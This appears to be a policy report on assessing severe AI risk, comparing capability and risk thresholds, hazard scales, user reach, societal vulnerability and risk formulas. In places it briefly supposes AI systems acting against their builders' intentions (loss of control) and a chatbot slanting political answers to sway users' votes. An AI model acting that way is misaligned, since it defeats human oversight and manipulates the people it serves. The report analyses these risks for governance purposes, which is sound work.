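Unlike a risk threshold, a capability threshold does not account for how likely anyone is to misuse the model. Suppose a company offers one copy of a model to a few hundred vetted scientists and lets anyone download another. Both copies meet the same capability threshold, but the downloadable one is more likely to end up with someone who wants to use it in an attack. The threshold also leaves out how many people the attack would reach and how well they could defend themselves.

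Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. Leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It could also make them too lax if attackers are more numerous or more skilled than the company assumed.

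Other industries do set risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would keep a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, regulators treat a plant's risk to a member of the public as unacceptable if the chance of death is above one in 10,000 a year, and as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million.

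Koessler and colleagues want governments or companies to use such limits to set capability thresholds. The government or company would first choose the limit, then model the routes to harm, then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. For example, a regulator might decide that a model must not add more than one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. If assessors expect two groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model, it must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The developer would then look for the test result that corresponds to this increase and make it the capability threshold.

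Using the same limit on expected deaths for hacking and biology helps a company treat the two risks consistently. If it sets the thresholds separately, it may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably enough. In the example, if twenty groups made an attempt instead of two, the permitted increase would fall to 0.005 percentage points, and no developer knows which number is right. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect either increase. Koessler and colleagues accept the objection. They cite the shortage of past incidents and researchers' poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models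 can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society's defences.

A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a biased estimate hard to detect. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have a different assessor estimate each stage of a route. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to bias the overall result.

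Even with good estimates, people would disagree about the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and both apply to industries with far more experience of accidents than AI developers have.

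Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies make decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, where those lie. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives up some of the discipline that made risk thresholds attractive. Koessler and colleagues explicitly allow a company whose risk estimates show that a capability threshold is too high to keep it anyway, either because the company distrusts the estimates or because the capability has large benefits.

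### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems by expected harm. In the resulting memo, Caputo and colleagues give numerical estimates a larger role and imagine tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with safeguards chosen in advance. For example, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 and 5 per cent might make both unacceptable.

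The method would depend on the kind of risk. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the best candidate for numerical tiers, because organisations already report incidents and AI is likely to cause minor damage to poorly defended systems before it causes major damage to well-defended ones. Assessors could use the early incidents to correct their estimates. For loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it, the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is hard to estimate. Where assessors could not use numerical tiers, they would write representative scenarios and judge how far each had come true. They would rely on capabilities alone only if they could not use scenarios either.

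This reverses the priority that Koessler and colleagues recommended a year earlier, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks because Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the baseline. They want to add information about attackers and defences, some of which governments would have to provide. They also propose a safety buffer that would put a model near the boundary between two tiers into the higher one. The buffer would be wider where measurements are less certain and where the tier is more dangerous, unlike the fixed tenfold margin in the earlier example from Raman and colleagues.

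Once a model is in a tier, a regulator could let the company choose its safeguards or prescribe them. A company that chooses its own would estimate how much each safeguard lowers the risk and what it costs, then pick any combination that brings the model's risk down to an acceptable level. This encourages companies to find cheaper safeguards, but it relies on estimates of how well each one works. Prescribed safeguards are less flexible and may suit a regulator that does not trust those estimates. Caputo and colleagues suggest that protection against theft might be worth requiring whatever it costs. They add that an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds, if attackers can remove them.

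Nobody has settled who should choose the boundaries. The memo says governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept, though companies currently decide this themselves. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in AI regulation.

### A proposed US hazard scale

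*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would have the US federal government grade hazards (press release, Targeted News Service, 17 November 2026). Kelly objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the companies' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, partly supports his complaint by acknowledging that risks, threat models and thresholds vary between developers.

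Under Kelly's plan, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a common set of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the level.

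Kelly's plan is one of several. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Such a regulator would need a way to decide which models are dangerous, and a common scale could provide one. In China, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, includes an appendix of principles for grading AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

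Kelly models the scale on two existing US systems. The Department of Energy puts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, largely according to how much radioactive material they hold and how far serious harm from a release could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends four biosafety levels for laboratories. The right level depends on the work and the microbe, including how severe a disease the microbe causes, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

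The comparison works well in one respect. Officials can require strong protection for a store of plutonium without first estimating the yearly chance of an accident, and a hazard scale for AI would likewise avoid the estimates that make risk thresholds difficult. AI companies already do something similar with capability thresholds, and Anthropic loosely based its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels. But Kasirzadeh doubts that different observers would measure and interpret Anthropic's levels consistently. A federal scale would replace many definitions with one, but the agencies would still need tests that give the same result whoever runs them.

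Hazard is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a capability test shows only the minimum that a model can do. A model's hazard can also rise after its release. Caputo and colleagues note that users may give an old model new software tools or more computing time per question, and that someone may discover a new way around its safeguards. Advances in software elsewhere do not make a store of plutonium more dangerous. Microbes evolve, so the biological comparison is closer here, but an AI scale would still need a rule for regrading models after release.

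AI differs most from nuclear and biological facilities in where the hazard is. Nuclear categories and biosafety levels apply to buildings, and many of their safeguards keep dangerous material inside. An AI company can protect its model from theft in much the same way, with guards, locks and secure computers. But it also sells access to the model, perhaps to millions of people, and these measures don't stop a customer from misusing it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, the hazard is no longer confined to a building that can be inspected.

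It is also unclear whether a model would receive one level or a separate level for each of the three dangers. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar choice that US regulators faced over rocket launches. The regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. They could combine the limits because all three used the same unit. Tests of hacking, biological knowledge and a tendency to resist control have no common unit, so separate levels would be more informative, and the strictest would determine how well the company must guard the model against theft.

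Six months is a short time to define all the levels. Agencies could test the levels for cyberattacks against real incidents, but for biological attacks with AI and severe loss of control they would have to rely on laboratory tests and expert judgement, and revise the levels as evidence came in.

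## Exposure and vulnerability: who is reached and how badly they are hurt

A hazard scale for AI models would leave out exposure and vulnerability, over which an AI developer has less control than over the hazard.

### Counting a model's users

The people who use a model are the easiest exposed group to count, and the EU AI Act treats their number as one sign of risk. A recital links systemic risk to a model's capabilities and its "reach", and an annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Reach has no standard definition, so Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

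Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input to which it responds. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. They exclude this indirect exposure because counting it would put every internet user within reach of the major models, which would make the measure useless to a regulator.

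They argue that a widely used model can pose a systemic risk even if it is far less capable than the best models. Their main concern is bias. Suppose a chatbot tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, and this changes the vote of one user in a thousand. That would change 10 votes if it had 10,000 users, but 20,000 votes if it had 20 million. A popular model could also reinforce gender stereotypes through the stories it writes, or spread misconceptions about climate change.

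Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. They expect it to cause less severe harm than dangerous capabilities would, but think some harm is almost certainly happening already. They support this with examples but do not measure how far a biased model moves opinion, so the size of the harm remains unknown.

The proposed measure is the number of users who send a model more than a set number of requests in a month. The minimum should be above one request, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. If a chatbot does not require registration, its provider would count internet addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

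Counting users is harder when a company builds its own product on someone else's model. If two million pupils use a homework app, the company that supplies the underlying model may see only one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's provider to report its users too. This would double-count people who use the same model through two products, but the researchers treat the error as negligible.

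Outsiders cannot measure a model's monthly use in the EU, because downloads and search traffic show only its popularity, and survey respondents often do not know which version of a model they are using. Even regulators lack the figures they would need to choose a threshold, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months first. They expect that companies would start reporting when a model has some thousands of users, and that reach would become relevant to its systemic risk at some millions.

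A criterion based on reach would bring more companies under rules written mainly for the most capable models. Some of those rules, such as requirements to protect a model from theft, do little about bias. Regulators would need staff who can assess social effects as well as dangerous capabilities.

### People who never use the model

A biased chatbot mainly exposes its own users to harm, while an attack using AI may expose almost only people who don't use the system.

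| Scenario | Who uses the model | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A popular chatbot gives slanted political answers | Millions of ordinary people | Mainly the same people |
| Criminals attack hospital software | A few attackers | Patients and staff at every hospital the attackers can reach |
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | A few attackers | Everyone who is susceptible and whom the infection could reach |

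A model with five users could therefore expose billions of people. The reach study does not cover such cases. It leaves out people who run a model privately on their own computers, because there are too few of them to affect a count in the millions. That makes sense when assessing bias, but when assessing the risk of a pathogen, a terrorist with a private copy might be the only user who matters. The study also leaves out models used in critical settings such as health care and infrastructure. An electricity company might have 50 staff who use an AI model, but a million households could lose power if the model fails.

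The Act is broader than the study. Its definition of systemic risk covers a significant market impact caused either by a model's reach or by harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. An assessor can assess the first kind of impact by counting users. For the second, the assessor has to work out who depends on the system under attack, or how a disease would spread through a population.

### What makes people vulnerable

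Hospitals are vulnerable in several ways. Hackers attack health care more than any other sector, increasingly with the help of AI, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, attributes the danger to regulatory failures, tight funding and industry consolidation. Some medical devices cannot receive security updates. Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, talks to Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven about protecting them. A hospital might, for example, keep an old scanner on a separate network.

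A failure at one supplier can disrupt many organisations that depend on it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, disrupted banks, airlines, police and telecommunications in Australia and cost more than A$1 billion (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, 2025). To reduce the risk that a supplier leaks data, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest choosing more trustworthy suppliers, giving them less access to places that hold sensitive data, or encrypting the data.

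Dependence on AI can create new weaknesses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how people could make society more vulnerable by giving an advanced AI system a high-stakes role with wide permissions. If a hospital lets an AI system set drug doses and its pharmacists stop checking them, errors they would once have caught will reach patients. The playbook also describes how highly advanced AI systems could themselves create a situation that leaves people vulnerable.

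Poor detection gives an attacker time. An intruder who goes unnoticed in a hospital's network for a month may be able to corrupt the backups as well as the live records. The hospital then recovers more slowly because its staff must first find a copy they can trust.

When a hospital recovers slowly from a cyber incident, the disruption can spread to other hospitals in the region. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected trouble in its network on 8 November 2026, according to NHPR's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026). It began diverting ambulances the next day and was still doing so on 3 December, as EMS1 reported in *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). By then a neighbouring hospital, Cheshire Medical Center, had asked ambulance crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere when it was safe.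 Investigators were still examining the incident in late November, but whether or not AI played any part, the strain on the region depended on how long the repair took and how many spare beds nearby hospitals had.

### Can a minor hazard cause a major catastrophe?

Research on human extinction has concentrated on dramatic hazards, such as asteroids, nuclear war and an AI system far more intelligent than people. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argue that this focus is too narrow, because a modest shock could also lead to extinction or permanent collapse if society were fragile enough, or if enough of it depended on whatever failed. They call slow or indirect catastrophes of this kind "boring apocalypses".

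Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. The global examples below come from their paper, and the hospital examples apply the same categories on a smaller scale.

| Origin of the vulnerability | Global example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: it comes with being human | People need a steady supply of food, water and air | Patients in intensive care cannot wait for treatment |
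| Passive: nobody has acted | There is no programme to deflect asteroids | The hospital has no offline backups |
| Active: people created it through carelessness | A solar flare could disable centralised electricity grids | Most hospitals in a region run the same software |
| Intentional: someone keeps it for a purpose | Intelligence services conceal software flaws so that they can exploit them | One of those flaws is in the hospital's records system |

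The origin of a vulnerability affects its remedy. A hospital without backups can buy some, but an intelligence service that benefits from a flaw has a reason to leave it open. Liu and colleagues classify exposure in a similar way and observe that people sometimes choose it. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remains unsafe even with better flood defences. Residents had reasons of culture, history and identity to return.

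Liu and colleagues accept that superintelligence deserves study, but want researchers to also consider how AI could lead to catastrophe without directly killing everyone. AI surveillance could weaken deterrence by revealing the location of nuclear weapons that a country had thought secure. Automated propaganda, cyberattacks and unemployment could spread so much distrust that governments stop cooperating against pandemics or climate change.

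Liu and colleagues support their argument with studies of past civilisations, some of which fell after small shocks. Those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere survived. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one connected system, so a collapse could now spread much further. This makes their scenario possible, but they do not estimate how likely it is. They also accept that a collapse would still need a trigger, and that a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, would be so extreme that vulnerability would hardly matter.

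Their categories are also hard to apply consistently. They list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure, while most other writers would call both of them hazards. An assessor who combined these lists with an ordinary hazard assessment could count the same AI system three times.

The idea has since appeared in disaster policy. According to *What could go wrong?*, an essay on lists of possible crises, a 2023 report from the UN's disaster-reduction office covers hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

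### Prevention, response and resilience

An assessor can also ask at what stage people could stop a catastrophe. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term survival impossible.

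In one example, terrorists release an engineered virus. AI developers contribute to prevention if their models refuse to help the terrorists, and companies that make DNA to order contribute if they screen orders for dangerous sequences. Response depends on detecting the outbreak early and slowing its spread, which is harder if the virus has a long incubation period. Resilience depends on people the virus does not reach, such as isolated communities or submarine crews.

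To cause extinction, the virus has to get past all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability as

p = c × g × e

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it occurs, and *e* is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. If these are 10 per cent, 20 per cent and 1 per cent, the probability of extinction is 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

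Halving any of the three numbers halves the probability of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise governments to compare relative reductions, not percentage points. Cutting *c* from 10 to 5 per cent would lower the probability to one in 10,000, while cutting *g* by the same five points, from 20 to 15 per cent, would lower it only to about one in 6,700.

Some layers can do little against certain hazards. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or storing food. In most other cases, each layer becomes more expensive to improve once the cheap measures are in place, so a government with a large budget should spend on all three.

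Some conditions weaken several layers of defence at once. A regional war can stop countries from cooperating on prevention and response, even if it poses no threat of extinction itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there. The congestion kept planes from using their separate taxi route. The distrust that Liu and colleagues fear AI could cause would also weaken several layers, even if nobody used an AI model in an attack.

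The formula does not show how a change to one layer affects another. Travel restrictions, for example, might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. The third layer matters only for the very worst outcomes, so whether people on submarines would survive is irrelevant when the harm threshold is 50 deaths.

### The same model in two countries

Imagine two countries with 100 hospitals each. In each country, a criminal group uses the same AI model to disable the largest supplier of hospital records software. In country A, five suppliers serve 20 hospitals each, and the hospitals practise restoring their records. In country B, one supplier serves 80 hospitals and another serves 20, and few hospitals have tested their backups. Suppose one extra patient dies for every 20 days that a hospital spends without its records.

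| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that lose their records | 20 | 80 |
| Days to restore them | 2 | 20 |
| Total hospital-days without records | 40 | 1,600 |
| Extra deaths | 2 | 80 |

Country B suffers 40 times as many deaths from the same hazard because four times as many hospitals lose their records (exposure) and each takes ten times as long to recover (capacity to cope). A test of the model's hacking ability would give the same score in both cases, but only the attack in country B would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries that California and New York use. The real gap might be wider, because staff who have practised working on paper would probably lose fewer patients per day.

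Using several suppliers does not necessarily reduce the average number of hospitals affected. If attackers have a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each supplier in a given year, an average of ten hospitals a year will lose their records in either country. Country A has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one break-in, compared with 19 per cent in country B, but each break-in affects only 20 hospitals. Concentration makes successful attacks rarer but larger, which matters a great deal for severe risk. A large supplier may also be able to afford better security, so splitting the contracts could raise the average, a drawback that faster recovery does not have.

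Different parties can change each part of the risk.

| Part | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The AI developer | Train the model to refuse attackers, and close their accounts |
| Exposure | Hospital managers and the health ministry | Use several suppliers, and limit what each one can access |
| Vulnerability | Hospitals and software suppliers | Repair flaws, and isolate devices that cannot receive updates |
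| Capacity to cope | Hospitals, ambulance services and the government | Test backups, practise on paper and agree where ambulances will go |

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust a model's safeguards to each country's vulnerability and preparedness. Country B might then get a version that refuses more requests about hacking. This would help against local criminals, but an attacker in country A could use the less restricted version against country B's hospitals. To prevent this, the developer would have to set its safeguards for the least prepared country that its users could attack. For a pathogen that spreads between people, that could be any country.

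### Who can measure a society's weaknesses?

A developer can test its model, but it has no way to inspect thousands of hospitals. The hospitals also have good reason not to tell a private company where their defences are weak, and a company that wants to release a model would have a reason to overstate society's defences.

The best reply is that health ministries and the regulators of banks and power companies can do the measuring, because they can demand information that a developer cannot. Gandhi and colleagues also think governments and regulators are well placed to collect data on preparedness.

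The framework uses indicators, which are measurable signs of something that nobody can measure directly. It groups them into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The last of these covers policies that reduce a risk over the longer term. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how much a country relies on digital services, how quickly organisations install security updates and how many security specialists the country is training.

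A trial on Australia showed that the results are hard to interpret. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the country in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, but only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. For biological threats, Australia scored perfectly on real-time disease surveillance but did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It also had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in OECD countries.

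Gandhi and colleagues did not combine these figures into a score because they had no baseline for how much preparedness is enough. Some of the data were old, and some indicators were only loosely related to what they wanted to measure. For example, they estimated the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of whom may know little about defending a hospital against cyberattacks.

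A good national average can also hide differences between organisations, such as a region whose hospitals all depend on a single badly protected supplier. A health regulator could find such weaknesses by listing each hospital's suppliers and requiring every hospital to time a recovery drill. Publishing the full results would give attackers a list of the easiest targets, so the regulator might tell AI developers only that, say, a third of hospitals take more than two weeks to recover.

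This approach works best for dangers whose targets are known. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over advanced AI but left it out because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess how prepared a society is for it. For such risks, assessors still rely largely on expert judgement, including surveys about which sectors are most vulnerable.

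## How the parts are combined into a level of risk

An assessor who has described the hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity to cope still has to decide how large the risk is. Many methods multiply these parts, or at least write the risk as their product. Multiplying averages works if the parts are real quantities that vary independently. In severe AI risk, the parts often don't meet both conditions, so the result may be too low, too high or meaningless.

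### The main formulas

Hendrycks and Mazeika write the risk from a given hazard as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They call this equation "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The hazard term covers both how severe and how common the hazard is. None of the terms has a unit, so the equation can't be used to calculate a number of deaths. It is useful mainly for finding ways to lower a risk. For example, a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research the same way. Making AI systems robust against attacks and unusual events reduces vulnerability, monitoring them reduces exposure, and removing dangerous tendencies such as dishonesty reduces the hazard.

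A longer version takes account of recovery:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

As the ability to cope approaches zero, the calculated risk grows without limit. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that people might have no ability to cope if they lost control of a powerful AI system. They conclude that the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is permanent by definition, is unlimited. Taken literally, this makes the equation useless for the worst risks, because it would give an infinite risk for both a one-in-ten and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. An assessor could not rank the two or tell whether a safeguard had helped.

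Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat such chances as equal in practice. They measure safety in "nines of reliability". A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 per cent of the time has three. In general, a system with a probability *p* of success has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, one more nine would make civilisation last ten times as long on average.

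Security analysts use a different formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

A training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), *Definition of Risk*, describes the formula as widely used. *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, outlines a method based on it for owners of power stations, ports and other infrastructure. *Danger Zone*, a review by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that most of this literature still defines risk by the formula's three parts. A report from the Federation of American Scientists applies the formula to AI.

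*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) examines the version in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss in a unit such as deaths a year. If criminals have a 10 per cent chance of attacking a hospital group in a given year and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding if they do, and a successful attack would kill 80 patients, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 80 = 2.4 deaths a year.

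The security formula uses "vulnerability" in yet another sense. It counts both the number of patients exposed and how badly they would suffer as part of "consequence". An assessor who moved a vulnerability figure from one formula to the other would get a meaningless result.

In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues adapt the climate scientists' method to the EU AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote. They object that the Act sorts AI systems into risk categories mainly by field of use, which can make the rules too strict for one system and too lenient for another in the same field. They add response to the usual three parts (hazard, exposure and vulnerability), following *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021).

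Each part consists of several "drivers", which can interact in three ways:

- Aggregate drivers arise independently but add to the same overall risk.
- Compounding drivers produce a particular effect in combination.
- Cascading drivers set off further drivers.

Novelli and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. If the training data is poor and nobody can inspect how the model works, the two problems may compound, so that the system discriminates and nobody notices. The harm is greater where society already discriminates against the same people, which is an interaction between hazard and vulnerability. One response is to remove data such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic or social background. The assessor considers all these interactions, judges how likely and how severe the harm is, and looks up the risk category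 in a grid. This method accounts for far more than multiplying three numbers would, but the assessor has to judge the strength of each interaction without a formula.

### Two parts that rise together

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a terrorist group uses an AI model to prepare and release a pathogen. An attack would expose 10 million people and kill 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000. The expected number of deaths is

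0.02 × 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 200 a year

All these figures are invented. The calculation also treats exposure and the death rate as fixed, but both would vary from one attack to another. They might well rise together, because an outbreak that reached more people would fill more hospital beds, and each patient would receive worse care.

Now suppose that an attack would cause either a small outbreak or a large one, with equal probability.

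| | Small outbreak | Large outbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 2 million | 18 million | 10 million |
| Death rate | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| Deaths | 400 | 32,400 | 16,400 |

The average exposure and death rate are the same as before, but an attack now kills 16,400 people on average instead of 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 200 to 328 a year (0.02 × 16,400).

The difference comes from a general rule about averages:

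average of (exposure × death rate) = average exposure × average death rate + covariance

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. In each outbreak, exposure and the death rate differ from their averages in the same direction, exposure by 8 million people and the death rate by 0.08 percentage points. The covariance is therefore 8,000,000 × 0.0008 = 6,400 deaths, which is the amount the simple product left out.

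Using the averages can also overstate the risk. If large outbreaks happened mainly in big cities with excellent hospitals, the attack might expose either 2 million people at a death rate of 0.18 per cent or 18 million at 0.02 per cent. Either would kill 3,600 people, and the expected number of deaths would be 72 a year. An assessor who knows only the averages cannot tell whether the right answer is 72, 200 or 328.

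### Why a threshold needs a distribution

When exposure and the death rate rise together, expected deaths go up by 64 per cent, but the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 5,000 people falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance falls because half of the possible attacks now kill only 400 people, whereas every attack in the first calculation killed 10,000.

| | Fixed exposure and death rate | Rising together | Moving in opposite directions |
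|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 328 | 72 |
| Yearly chance of more than 50 deaths | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of more than 5,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| Yearly chance of more than 20,000 deaths | 0 | 1% | 0 |

The link between exposure and vulnerability can therefore raise or lower the chance of a severe outcome, depending on the harm threshold. At a threshold of 50 deaths, close to the one in the Californian and New York laws, the link makes no difference. At 5,000 deaths it halves the chance, and at 20,000 it raises the chance from zero to 1 per cent a year.

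The expected number of deaths doesn't show any of this. To find out how often harm would exceed a threshold, an assessor needs a probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible amount of harm. Two risks with the same average can have very different distributions. An expected loss of 200 deaths a year could mean 200 deaths every year, or a one-in-1,000 chance each year of 200,000 deaths. Only the second risk could count as severe under OpenAI's definition.

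Engineers already use distributions to assess flood risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), by a committee of scientists that advised the US government, describes the method. Analysts estimate the chance that a river's flow will exceed each level in a given year, then how high the water would rise, whether the levees would hold, and how much property the flood would destroy. At each step they use a range of outcomes and their probabilities instead of a single number. FEMA's software combines these estimates with census data on the buildings in the flood's path.

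Even so, the results are rough. Records of a river's flow usually cover 50 to 100 years, which is too short to show how often a once-in-1,000-years flood occurs, so hydrologists look for geological traces of older floods. The National Research Council notes that well-established risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, or more. If the 2 per cent chance of an attack in the example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure might be between about 0.7 and 6 per cent. People assessing AI risk have no record comparable to a river's, so they should expect even wider ranges.

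*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of which came from aviation, nuclear power and banking. No company expressed the amount of risk it would accept as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

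Stelling and colleagues treat the missing product as a gap. Adding one would only partly fill that gap, because a product does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare enormous ones. A company could instead state the highest yearly chance it would accept of harm above its threshold, as British and Swiss regulators do for accidents that kill 1,000 people. It could perhaps also set a lower maximum chance for harm a hundred times as large.

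### Cox's case against the security formula

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect first. Several methods in use ranked them by threat × vulnerability × consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that such rankings could direct money to the wrong places. He criticised the formula for ignoring correlations between its parts and for treating attackers as if they did not think.

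Suppose a criminal group attacks one supplier of hospital software a year. Half the suppliers are small and well protected. An attack on one of these has a 10 per cent chance of success and would kill 20 patients if it succeeded. The other half are large and badly protected, and an attack on one would have a 50 per cent chance of success and kill 100 patients if it succeeded. The average chance of success is 30 per cent and the average number of deaths from a successful attack is 60, so a health ministry that multiplied the averages would expect 18 deaths a year.

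If the group picked suppliers at random, the true expected toll would be (0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) / 2 = 26, because the large suppliers are both easier to break into and more damaging to lose. But a group that wanted to do harm would always attack a large supplier, and the expected toll would then be 50.

Now suppose the group could attack water companies instead, with an expected 22 deaths per attack. The formula ranks water companies (22) above hospital suppliers (18), although hospital suppliers are the greater danger. Brown and Cox (2011) stress this kind of reversal in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

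Attackers also respond to defences. If the ministry made the large suppliers as secure as the small ones, the expected toll of an attack on them would fall from 50 to 10. The group would then switch to water companies, so the country's expected loss would fall from 50 deaths a year to 22. That is a reduction of 28, not the 40 the ministry would calculate from its own figures.

Cox's remaining objections concern how officials use the results. Risks that analysts estimate separately do not always add up to the total. Two data centres that back each other up may each seem unimportant, since the loss of either would cause little disruption, but the loss of both could be disastrous. A ranking also does not show where money would do the most good. If $10 million could cut either a risk of 100 expected deaths by 5 per cent or a risk of 40 expected deaths by half, spending it on the larger risk would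 save 5 lives, while spending it on the smaller one would save 20.

The terms can be ambiguous. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker who strikes only on the rare day when the guards are absent will fail less often than one who strikes sooner. The chance that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as the defences, so an analyst cannot estimate it by inspecting the defences alone.

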